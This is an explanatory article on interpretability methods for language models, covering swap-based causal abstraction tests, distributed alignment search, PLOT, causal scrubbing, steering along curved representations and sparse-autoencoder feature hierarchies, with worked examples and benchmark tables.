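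Such predictions are much harder to satisfy by accident. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a study of multimodal language models, tests one on problems with two successive actions. In one pair, the base's intermediate value is 2 and its second action adds 3. The source's intermediate value is 12, so the swap should produce 12 + 3 = 15, which differs from both the base's answer of 5 and the source's answer of 11. The experiment swapped single-token activations at eight depths and three positions for each of 16 pairs, and none of the 384 swaps gave the predicted output. This is good evidence that the intermediate value isn't stored at any single location tested, although 384 swaps of the same 16 pairs amount to far fewer than 384 independent tests. The value may still be spread across several tokens.

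Tests on real networks also need baselines. Two common ones are a random subspace of the same size as the proposed one and the full activation vector at the same place. Muratore and Mathis report both for MIB, a public benchmark of interpretability methods. The table gives the percentage of matching pairs for each baseline at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, next to the score of a subspace that an established method learned from examples.

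| Variable | Random subspace | Full vector | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of the correct option | 31 | 100 | 100 |
| Position of the correct option | 33 | 68 | 91 |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 26 | 45 | 65 |

The random scores are well above zero, probably because the predicted answer for many pairs is the one the network would have given anyway. For the label, copying the full vector already scores 100, so the learned subspace's perfect score is little evidence that it has isolated anything. For the position, the learned subspace scores 91, a substantial improvement on the baselines' 68 and 33. The carry result is harder to judge because the learned subspace clearly beats both baselines but still fails on a third of the pairs. On the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the learned subspace and the full vector both score 35 on the carry.

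### The 2021 study of natural-language inference

Researchers used an early version of the swap test in 2020. Geiger, Lu and colleagues set out the procedure in three stages in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021): stating an algorithm, searching for locations that might carry its variables, and checking those locations with swaps. They applied it to natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

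The sentences came from templates full of quantifiers and negations, such as "every silly professor sells not every book". An algorithm had labelled the sentence pairs by comparing matching words, then the phrases those words form, and so on up a tree. The researchers trained two networks on the hardest version of this dataset. One was based on BERT, a transformer, and reached 88% accuracy on new examples. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, and reached 46%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did well because it had learned something like the tree.

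They tested 13 variables one at a time, trying dozens of locations for each. Each variable was the relation between two matching parts of the sentences, such as the two objects ("book" in one and "chair" in the other). They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran the swap on all million ordered pairs.

They looked for the largest subset of examples in which every pair matched in both directions, rather than reporting an average over these pairs. The subset had to include at least one pair where the swap changed the algorithm's answer. For the relation between the objects, the best location in BERT was in the fourth layer, above an adjective in the first sentence, and the subset contained 383 of the 1,000 examples. The LSTM's largest subset for the same variable had 7. For the other 12 variables, BERT's subsets ranged from 55 to 214 examples, and the LSTM's never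 exceeded 25.

The contrast between the networks is strong evidence that BERT had learned some of the structure that the LSTM lacked. The 383 figure is harder to interpret, because the search picks the subset after seeing which swaps worked, and so can find inputs on which a wrong variable works. On the threshold network, the sum neuron correctly scores nine out of nine, but the neuron for a still scores four, from the inputs (0, 1), (0, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). On these inputs, a alone determines whether the sum reaches 3.

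Geiger and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing 22 neighbouring hypotheses, in which the variable depended on one more word or on one or two fewer. All scored lower, but some only slightly. Adding the subject noun of the first sentence gave a subset of 372, which is too close to 383 to rule that version out confidently. The swaps were still far more selective than probes, which could decode the relation between the objects from nearly every location tried.

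### Tracking beliefs in a larger language model

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested a longer algorithm in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. For example, the first drink might be beer and the second coffee, with coffee as the right answer.

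According to the proposed algorithm, the network numbers the drinks in order of appearance, finds the number of the drink that answers the question, and uses that number to look up the word. At the last token before the answer, the network should therefore represent "second drink" in earlier layers and "coffee" in later ones.

To test this, they used source stories with new drinks and the characters and containers in the opposite order. Suppose the source's answer is tea, the first drink in its story. If a swap at the last token moves the word, the network should now answer "tea". If it moves the number, the network should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

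They ran the swap on 80 cases at every layer. Between layers 34 and 52, the network consistently gave the "beer" type of answer. After layer 56, it gave the "tea" type in all 80 cases. So the network seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56. This is much more convincing than a high score at one layer, because the two variables imply different answers for the same swap, and each answer appeared where the algorithm placed its variable.

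The algorithm also predicts that some swaps will not change the answer. It copies the order numbers of the characters and containers to two places, beside the drink and beside the question, and finds the drink by matching the copies. Changing the numbers at their origin changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. If the experimenter holds the drink's activations fixed, only the copy beside the question changes, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The answer did switch for swaps made between layers 20 and 34, but only when the drink's activations were held fixed.

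A related experiment shows that testing one location at a time can miss a variable. In the base story, one character can't see what the other does, so the right answer is "unknown". In the source story, the character can see it. Swapping activations at the sentence about visibility changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and swapping them at the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets of activations were swapped together. An experimenter who tried one location at a time might have concluded that the network lost the information for several layers. The failed swaps in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* could have a similar cause.

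All these stories follow simple templates, and the tests use only stories that the model answers correctly. With 80 cases, the tests could also miss a failure rate of up to about 4%. Within those limits, this is one of the better examples of a swap test on a large model, mainly because the predictions are specific.

### What a pass leaves untested

A swap can insert only values that the network produces on some real input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) formalises this limitation. A *constructive abstraction* requires intervening and summarising to commute for every value the low-level parts can take, while an *interchange abstraction* requires this only for values the network computes from inputs. Every constructive abstraction is therefore an interchange abstraction, but the reverse does not hold.

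A variant of the threshold network shows the gap. Let S be the value of the sum neuron, and suppose that the network computes its output as

max(0, S − 2) − max(0, S − 3) − max(0, S − 4)

For the sums 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the network is right on every input and passes all 81 swaps. But if the experimenter sets the neuron to 5, the output is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, when it should be 1 because 5 is at least 3. No swap could have revealed this error because no input produces a 5. Steering could easily produce one, for instance by adding 1 to the neuron on the input (2, 2).

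We can reasonably ignore a neuron value that never occurs if we only want to explain how the network handles its usual inputs, but not if we plan to control the network by changing that neuron's activation.

Even interchange abstraction requires more than most experiments test. Lorenz and Tull's definition covers every combination of the algorithm's intermediate variables, with values that may come from several sources at once. Testing each variable alone can miss failures that occur only when two change together.

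Papers also use "causal abstraction" for conditions of different strength. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, calls an algorithm a causal abstraction of a network if the two agree on every pair in a given dataset. By that definition, the variant above passes. *PLOT* treats a high IIA as support for the pairing on the tested pairs, which does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction. *PLOT*'s usage is safer, and readers should check which one a published result follows.

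Passing a swap test also supports a claim only about the kinds of input tested. Muratore and Mathis found subspaces in Gemma 2 2B that carried the position of the correct option, then changed the option labels without retraining. Every swap still worked with lowercase letters. When the base had digits as labels, the network followed the source's position on fewer than half of the pairs, although it answered 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly. Swaps from a source with digits to a base with the original labels worked on more than 92% of pairs. The subspace apparently holds the position whatever the source's labels are, but the network does not rely on it alone when it has to answer with a digit. Testing only letters would not have revealed this. Muratore and Mathis also warn that a subspace can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the variable, which even a perfect IIA would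 not reveal.

Interventions can also use constructed values instead of recorded ones. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximate a network's representation of a sentence with a formula that combines each word's vector with a vector for its role and sums the results. They can then edit the representation without a source sentence. When they move "clever" from the subject to the object in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaves as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". They tested the formula on seven language models, including GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such edits allow more interventions than swaps do, but the edited state in this example is still one that an ordinary sentence would produce, so the example doesn't test states like the 5 in the threshold network.

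Muratore and Mathis go further and train a small controller to write chosen values into a subspace, including mixtures of answers that no prompt in their data produced. On the multiple-choice task, the resulting probabilities differed from the requested ones by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.44 without any edit, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). They trained the subspace and the controller together for this purpose, so the result shows that such control is possible, but not that every subspace that passes a swap test allows it.

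### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also swaps activations, but it checks that behaviour stays the same. Geiger and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction* includes it among the methods its theory covers. The experimenter states a hypothesis about what each part of the network carries and which parts don't matter. For each input, they replace a part's activation with its value on another input, chosen at random from those the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Parts that supposedly don't matter get values from any random input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

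One false hypothesis is that the neuron for a carries T and the neuron for b doesn't matter. To test it, scrubbing sets the first neuron to the value of a from a random input with the same T, and the second to the value of b from any random input. The output then matches the original 70% of the time on average, hardly better than the 67% for a network that always outputs 0. When the hypothesis is that the sum neuron carries T, scrubbing never changes the output.

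An interchange test leaves the rest of the network at its base values, while scrubbing can randomise everything the hypothesis leaves out. Scrubbing is therefore the better check on whether the named parts are sufficient. However, it never tests a predicted change in the answer, and average performance can hide errors that cancel out. A hypothesis that treats too much detail as important also passes more easily, because fewer inputs count as equivalent. If each input is equivalent only to itself, scrubbing changes nothing and the hypothesis passes automatically.

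## Finding the low-level part that carries the variable

To run a swap test, the experimenter has to find the part of the model that carries the variable. For the coconut question, this was a subspace of the 2,304-dimensional activation space at the last token in layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Checking neurons one by one often fails to find such a subspace.

### Why swapping neurons can fail

The network with two rotated bits, from *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues, shows the difficulty. It computes whether two bits, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden neurons store the bits in axes tilted by 20 degrees:

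y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output neuron undoes the tilt, adds the two recovered bits and outputs 1 if the total is 2.

Suppose an experimenter guesses that y₁ carries x₁. The base input (0, 1) gives the neuron values (0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 0) gives (0.94, −0.34). In the algorithm, setting the base's x₁ to 1 makes both bits 1, so the predicted output is 1. In the network, replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (0.94, 0.94). When the output neuron undoes the tilt, it recovers 0.56 and 1.20 instead of 1 and 1. These add up to 1.77, so the neuron outputs 0. The swap moved x₁ only about halfway to 1 and also changed x₂, which should have stayed the same.

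This swap matches the prediction on 13 of the 16 possible pairs, but only because the predicted output is usually 0. It matches on only one of the four pairs where the predicted output is 1.

The swap works if the experimenter undoes the tilt first. The base and source then become (0, 1) and (1, 0) again, and swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Reapplying the tilt gives the neuron values (1.28, 0.60), and the network outputs 1. This works for every pair and for either bit. But in a real network, nobody knows the angle, and there are thousands of axes to rotate.

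### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation from examples. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It works as follows:

1. Choose a location, such as one token in one layer, and a number of dimensions, k.
2. Take a rotation R of the activation vector, which at first is arbitrary.
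3. Rotate the base's and the source's activations, replace the base's first k coordinates with the source's, rotate back and let the network finish its run.
4. Compute the loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the network now gives to the algorithm's predicted answer.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the loss, and repeat over many pairs. The network's own weights stay fixed.
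6. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

Training uses the loss instead of IIA because IIA only counts how often the target answer is the most likely one. If a small rotation raises p from 0.3 to 0.4 but another answer is still more likely, IIA stays the same but the loss falls, so the loss can guide the search.

If A is the matrix made of the first k rows of R, the swap in step 3 is

h_new = h_base + AᵀA(h_source − h_base)

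In the two-bit network, k is 1 and A is (0.94, −0.34). The source minus the base is (0.60, −1.28), and its product with A is 1. The swap therefore adds 1 × (0.94, −0.34) to the base's (0.34, 0.94), which gives (1.28, 0.60) as before.

A larger k can raise the score but locates the variable less precisely. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, so that (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true but (A, B, C, C) is false. The algorithm has two variables, which represent whether the first pair is equal and whether the second pair is equal. In a layer of 16 neurons, DAS scored 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. But two subspaces of eight dimensions fill the whole layer, so the perfect score does little to show where in the layer the variables are. A sensible choice is the smallest k that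 scores about as well as larger ones on input pairs set aside for this decision.

These scores came from the pairs used to train the rotation. *PLOT* later tested DAS on the same task, choosing the layer and k on one set of pairs and scoring DAS on a held-out set. DAS averaged 99.7% over ten runs, so it can find a variable that generalises, at least in a small network.

Boundless DAS learns the subspace's size, k, as well as the rotation, so the experimenter doesn't have to try each k separately. Muratore and Mathis describe two other variants. MDAS also trains the subspace so that changing it leaves other attributes unchanged, and HyperDAS uses a second network to search over token positions. All these methods still need an algorithm to supply the predicted answers.

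Even a perfect score does not show what the subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues tested a BERT model on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" in the first and "car" in the second. Their algorithm included a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and another for negation, which reverses the answer. DAS found 256-dimensional subspaces for both variables in layer 9, with an IIA of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside the entailment subspace and found a part that carried the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 98%. This suggests that the entailment subspace represented the two words rather than whether one entails the other.

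The same check on the equality network scored 51%, about chance. That network had computed the relation and discarded the objects. IIA alone doesn't distinguish these two cases, so it is useful to also test whether the subspace can be split into the variable's inputs.

### How the candidates rank on MIB and RAVEL

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MIB* to compare methods on fixed tasks and swaps. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and grade-school science questions from the ARC dataset.

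MIB also includes part of RAVEL, an earlier benchmark about the attributes of cities. A method has to change one attribute in the model (continent, country or language) without changing the other two.

The candidates are whole activation vectors, single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and DAS subspaces. Swapping the whole vector requires no training. For neurons, principal components and SAE features, a mask trained on examples selects which ones to swap. DAS also trains on examples, but it learns its own directions rather than selecting from a fixed set. The table shows IIA in percent at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, as compiled by Muratore and Mathis.

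| Candidate | Position, colour questions | Position, science questions | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 | 33 | 26 | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 72 | 45 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Neurons | 73 | 82 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Principal components | 74 | 83 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE features | 65 | 67 | 55 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| DAS subspace | 91 | 84 | 65 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

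Mueller and colleagues concluded that DAS performs best and that SAE features are no better than neurons. In this table, SAE features score lower than neurons in every column. On Gemma, the scores are within a point of each other in three of the six columns, and neurons score much higher in the other three. This is disappointing but not very surprising, since an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, and it can do that without having a feature for "second option".

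The RAVEL scores are inflated because half of the test pairs concern an attribute that the swap should leave unchanged, so even a random subspace scores between 51 and 62. For language, DAS covers only 30% of the distance from the random subspace's score to a perfect score, compared with 87% for position in the colour questions. SAE features do no better than the random subspace for language.

Averages can also hide failures on the hardest pairs. Muratore and Mathis retrained DAS for the position variable on Gemma and scored it separately by type of pair. DAS was right on every pair where only the position differed between base and source. On the 44 pairs where the labels also differed and the predicted answer was not the source's own answer, DAS was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for copying the whole vector.

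Newer work has narrowed the gap between DAS and its competitors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a competition based on MIB made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Non-linear projections are harder to interpret because a flexible enough map can produce a match that is little evidence of how the network works. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead describes activations by their local geometry, without using labels. This method consistently beat other unsupervised methods on the colour questions and RAVEL, and was often competitive with supervised ones.

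### PLOT: narrowing the search

DAS trains a separate rotation for each layer, token and dimension, which is slow on a large model. *PLOT* first finds likely locations by comparing the effects of swaps, without training any rotation.

For each variable in the algorithm, it records how the output changes when that variable is swapped on a set of pairs. It does the same for each candidate location in the network. These lists of changes are called effect signatures. In the threshold network, for example, we can compare the variable T (whether a + b is at least 3) with three neurons on three pairs:

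| Swapped | Base (0, 1), source (1, 2) | Base (2, 2), source (0, 1) | Base (1, 1), source (2, 1) | Squared distance from T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T in the algorithm | +1 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Neuron for a + b | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Neuron for a | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Neuron for b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

PLOT matches variables to locations with optimal transport, a method for finding the best way to move one distribution onto another. Each variable has some weight to distribute over the locations. The method multiplies the weight sent to each location by the squared distance between the variable's signature and the location's, and minimises the total. Standard optimal transport requires every location to receive its quota, so the three neurons would have to share T's weight equally. When many locations may be irrelevant, PLOT uses an "unbalanced" version that relaxes the quotas, so most of the weight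 can go to the neuron for a + b.

A second set of pairs determines how many of the top locations to swap and how strongly, and a third set provides the final score. PLOT can also work in stages, first choosing a layer and then searching for neurons or principal components within it. Alternatively, PLOT can choose the layer and DAS can then search within it.

On the equality task, PLOT scored 99.3% using individual neurons and took 4 seconds, compared with 184 for DAS. In the original DAS paper, a search over blocks of adjacent neurons scored only 60% on this task. The two papers trained different networks, but the gap suggests that the earlier search failed partly because it considered too few combinations of neurons. A poor score for neurons is therefore weak evidence that a variable needs rotated axes.

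The results on the colour questions are more mixed. This table averages IIA over the position and the label of the correct option in Gemma 2 2B, using only the last token:

| Method | IIA (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| DAS at every layer | 90 | 510 |
| PLOT to choose the layer, then DAS | 88 | 25 |
| Two-stage PLOT with principal components | 86 | 68 |
| Mask over principal components | 86 | 15 |
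| Mask over SAE features | 76 | 15 |
| Mask over neurons | 72 | 14 |

PLOT is most useful here as a guide for DAS, which it makes about 20 times faster but lowers its score by two points. PLOT alone takes over four times as long as a mask over principal components and scores about the same. The mask scores 94% on the label but only 77% on the position, where DAS reaches 92%.

### Programmable Semantic Interventions: working without a full algorithm

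DAS also requires an algorithm that gives the right answer after every swap. For many tasks, nobody can write one. For example, no short program can answer grade-school science questions.

Muratore and Mathis replace the algorithm with a "semantic program", which consists of a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change the network's probabilities over that list. If the variable is the position of the correct option, the list is the question's labels in order.

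Suppose the network gives the coconut question's second label, C, a probability of 0.70 and the other three labels 0.05 each. These probabilities sum to 0.85, and dividing each by this total gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the network's reading. Under the rule for position, the base should have the source's reading after a swap. If the source's reading is mostly on its fourth label, the base's should be too, even though the two questions use different letters. Training adjusts the subspace until the base's reading after the swap is close to the source's.

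The rule can be conditional. For RAVEL, the base takes the source's reading if the prompt is about the swapped attribute and otherwise keeps its own.

With the same number of training steps, this method scored 89% to 92% on the position variable in Gemma, depending on the loss, and DAS scored 92%. Muratore and Mathis also tested which part of DAS's supervision matters. Shuffling which source was paired with which base lowered the score by at most 1.3 points, while drawing the sources from the base prompts instead of the benchmark's source prompts lowered it by 5.6. Collecting varied sources is therefore probably a better use of effort than pairing them carefully.

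The method helps most on questions that the network sometimes gets wrong. Gemma answers about 80% of the science questions correctly. Muratore and Mathis trained one subspace on the network's own probabilities and another on the official answers, then tested both on 111 pairs where the network had answered the source question incorrectly. After the swap, the network gave the source's wrong answer on 86% of pairs with the first subspace and 72% with the second. The first subspace therefore carries the network's own value more faithfully, even when that value is wrong.

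The method depends on the network having a clear reading. On RAVEL it performs worse than DAS for every attribute and model, and for the continent variable the correct value ranks first in the reading on only 44% of prompts. Writing the list of answers can also require much of the knowledge that the method is meant to avoid. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing it requires knowing what a carry does.

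### Concepts that lie on curves

A concept's values can lie on a curve within a subspace. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). If an experimenter swaps only the first coordinate from Thursday into Monday, the result is (−0.90, 0), halfway between Thursday and Friday. The swap needs both dimensions because no single direction carries the weekday.

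Even in the right subspace, steering in a straight line can also lead to points that don't represent any day. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre of the circle, where there are no days. A path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested both straight and curved paths in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a loop for weekdays and months and had two ends for letters and ages. They then moved the activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the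 curve.

Along the curve, probability moved steadily through the neighbouring answers. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more likely than any of the days or other answers. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the outputs strayed from those the model produces without intervention. Lower is better:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
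|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The search did not use the curve. For weekdays, the curve explained 77% of the variation in the activations found, compared with 42% for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 47% and 24%. This is stronger evidence than the first experiment gave that the curve matters in the model, although the match for ages is loose.

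The language-model results on these four concepts come only from layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 32 layers, so activations this late may largely reflect the answer it is about to give, which would make a match with the outputs less surprising. The method also worked on a small video model and on grids of arbitrary words that a model learned from its prompt. In the grids, the method could change the horizontal position without changing the vertical one.

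A swap that covers the whole curve avoids the problem because it moves directly from one real value to another. The curve matters when the experimenter wants to set a value in between or change a value gradually.

### Choosing a method

An experimenter can start by swapping whole activation vectors at each layer and token to find where they affect the answer. At the most promising locations, the experimenter can first try a mask over principal components, which takes little compute. If the mask fails on pairs whose predicted answer differs from both inputs' own answers, the experimenter can try DAS next, using PLOT to narrow the search if there are too many locations.

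If nobody can write the algorithm, a semantic program can replace it, as long as there are only a few possible answers and the network puts most of its probability on them. SAE features are worth testing when the claim is about those features, but are a poor default for locating a variable. If the concept's values have a natural order or form a cycle, the subspace needs enough dimensions to contain the whole curve they form, and any steering should follow that curve.

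## Comparing broad features with the narrower features beneath them

The high-level representation may be a broad feature, such as "weekday", and the low-level one a narrower feature, such as "Sunday". In that case there is no algorithm to predict the output, so the test compares the measured effects of changing each feature.

A broad feature matches the narrower features beneath it if it has the effects they share, and if the rest of each narrower feature only affects which specific concept becomes more likely. For example, the "weekday" feature should make all seven days more likely, while whatever is specific to the "Sunday" feature should favour Sunday over the other days.

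### Feature splitting and absorption

Researchers usually find such features with sparse autoencoders, and the results depend on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, as when "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". A probe using both features predicted "starts with L" much better than a probe using one. Splitting like this does little harm, because the two features together still cover the parent concept.

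Feature absorption causes more trouble. Another dictionary for the same model has a feature that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short", even though the model can spell the word. A feature for "short" fires instead, and its direction has a component along the "starts with S" direction. That component is only about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activations.

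The sparsity penalty explains this. An SAE needs two active features to represent "short" with a parent and a child, but it can get the same reconstruction with only the child active if the child includes the parent's direction. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features, one of which could fire only when another did. The SAE recovered the two independent features perfectly. For the other pair, the parent feature stopped firing whenever the child was active, and the child's direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

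Absorption can make a parent feature look unnecessary. Ablating the "starts with S" feature on the token "short" does nothing, because the feature is inactive there. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect of any feature on the model's ability to name the first letter. The model was using the parent concept, but the dictionary had stored it in the "short" feature.

Small dictionaries have a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the one it learns includes part of the other, because this lowers the average reconstruction error. A parent direction from a small dictionary may therefore contain some of its children, while a child direction from a large one may contain its parent.

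### Removing the parent from the child

A child direction can contain its parent even when the SAE works perfectly. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build on earlier evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. In symbols, the child direction is

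u = v + αr

where v is the parent direction, r is the part specific to the child, and α is the size of that part. Both v and r have length 1, and they are perpendicular.

In the three-neuron example, v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represented "weekday". Suppose r = (0, 0, 1) distinguishes Sunday from the other days and α is 0.5. The Sunday direction is then (0.6, 0.8, 0.5), and steering with it also adds the whole weekday direction. To test only the part specific to Sunday, the experimenter subtracts the child's projection onto the parent:

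u′ = u − (u · v)v = (0.6, 0.8, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0, 0, 0.5)

Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature for "short". After that, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect on the first-letter answer. The feature had influenced that answer through the parent direction it had absorbed.

They took the parent direction from a probe, which avoids a problem with hedged features. Let v be the true parent direction and r the part specific to the child. Suppose the dictionary's parent is v + 0.25r, roughly the mixture in one of the toy models in *Feature Hedging*, and the child is v + r. Subtracting the child's projection onto this parent leaves −0.18v + 0.71r, which has lost some of r and contains a negative amount of v. Steering with this result would make the whole category less likely, which could look as if the child were suppressing its siblings.

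### The procedure

1. **Pair a parent with its children**, using both their directions and the inputs on which they fire.
2. **Choose two output measures.** One compares the category with everything else, such as days against other words. The other compares members of the category, such as Sunday against the other days.
3. **Set matched strengths** for the interventions.
4. **Intervene on the parent and on each child separately**, over many prompts.
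5. **Remove the parent direction from each child** and repeat.
6. **Run controls** with random directions, unrelated features and reversed signs.

If the features form a true hierarchy, steering should give this pattern:

| Direction added | Days against other words | Sunday against other days |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Rises | No change |
| Sunday | Rises | Rises |
| Sunday with weekday removed | No change | Rises |
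| Random | No change | No change |

The usual way to match a broad parent feature with a narrower child feature is activation coverage, which requires the parent to be active on nearly all inputs that activate the child. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) show that coverage alone can accept false pairs. In one of their dictionaries, a feature for time words such as "today" and "morning" qualified as the parent of a feature for political words such as "Republican", because the time feature also fired weakly on the political words. They therefore also require both features to point along the child concept's direction, which they estimate with a probe. Coverage can also miss real pairs, because an absorbed parent is inactive exactly when its child is active.

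Matching steering strengths is difficult because equally large pushes can disrupt a model's output by different amounts. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), steering against a chosen group of three features produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 samples. Five unrelated groups, scaled so that each push was about equally large, produced none in 360 samples. This is a good control for the placeholder text, but the equally large pushes made between 8% and 54% of samples degenerate, depending on the group.

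Another option is to match the total change in the model's output probabilities, as Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) did in their steering tests in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*. This makes it easier to compare which words each feature promotes, but the experimenter can no longer compare how strong the features are. It is best to report results at several strengths.

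The sign of each match also needs checking, because researchers often match features by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, which treats a direction and its opposite as the same. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which this made the code steer a feature the wrong way, and a real effect was measured as exactly zero. Steering can also have the opposite effect on some prompts, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) notes, so testing a single prompt is not enough.

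### The weekday experiment

Shafran and colleagues studied how a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately, represent the days of the week. They factorised the recorded neuron activations into features, each a weighted combination of a few neurons that tend to fire together. The features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own.

They gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one group of neurons at a time, and recorded how much the logit of each day's name changed. Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying a single day's own neurons had these effects:

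| Day whose own neurons they amplified | Change in that day | Average change in the other six | Range across the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | +2.0 | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday | +0.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday | +2.5 | −3.1 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday | +4.5 | −0.6 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday | +1.3 | −2.4 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday | +2.4 | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday | +2.6 | −1.2 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

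Each day's neurons raised that day and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. In the two exceptions, Thursday's neurons slightly raised Wednesday, and Saturday's raised Sunday.

This is close to the expected pattern, and the experiment separates the levels by design because each day's own group excludes the shared neurons. However, Tuesday's neurons raised Tuesday by only 0.5 and lowered the seven days by 2.3 on average, so they affected the whole category more than they should have. This may be because two groups with no neurons in common can still write to overlapping directions in the layer's output.

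The main weakness is that the results cover only the names of days. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a rise of 5 or 6 in the logits for day names matters only if those for other words rose less. A comparison with months and unrelated words would show whether the shared neurons represent days. The experiment also used only one prompt, and the published results include no random group of neurons for comparison. The results illustrate the hierarchy well but are only moderate evidence for it.

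### How much of the children's effect the parent covers

Shafran and colleagues also ran a broader test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They built a dataset of 873 sentences about everyday things and their parts, such as a car and its tires, and extracted narrow features from the models' activations. They factorised those features to obtain broader ones.

For each feature, tokens were ranked by how much their logits rose when the feature was amplified, over 20 prompts. Coverage is the share of tokens in the children's top-10 lists that also appear in the parent's top 50. For example, three children with no top-10 tokens in common have 30 between them, and if 15 of those are in the parent's top 50, coverage is 0.5.

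| Model | Parents tested | Coverage | Coverage for random pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The children's lists hardly overlapped, so the parents were not just matching a few tokens that all their children promoted. The coverage figures may be too low for large families. A parent with ten children can score at most about 0.5, because its list holds only 50 tokens, while its children's lists together hold about 100.

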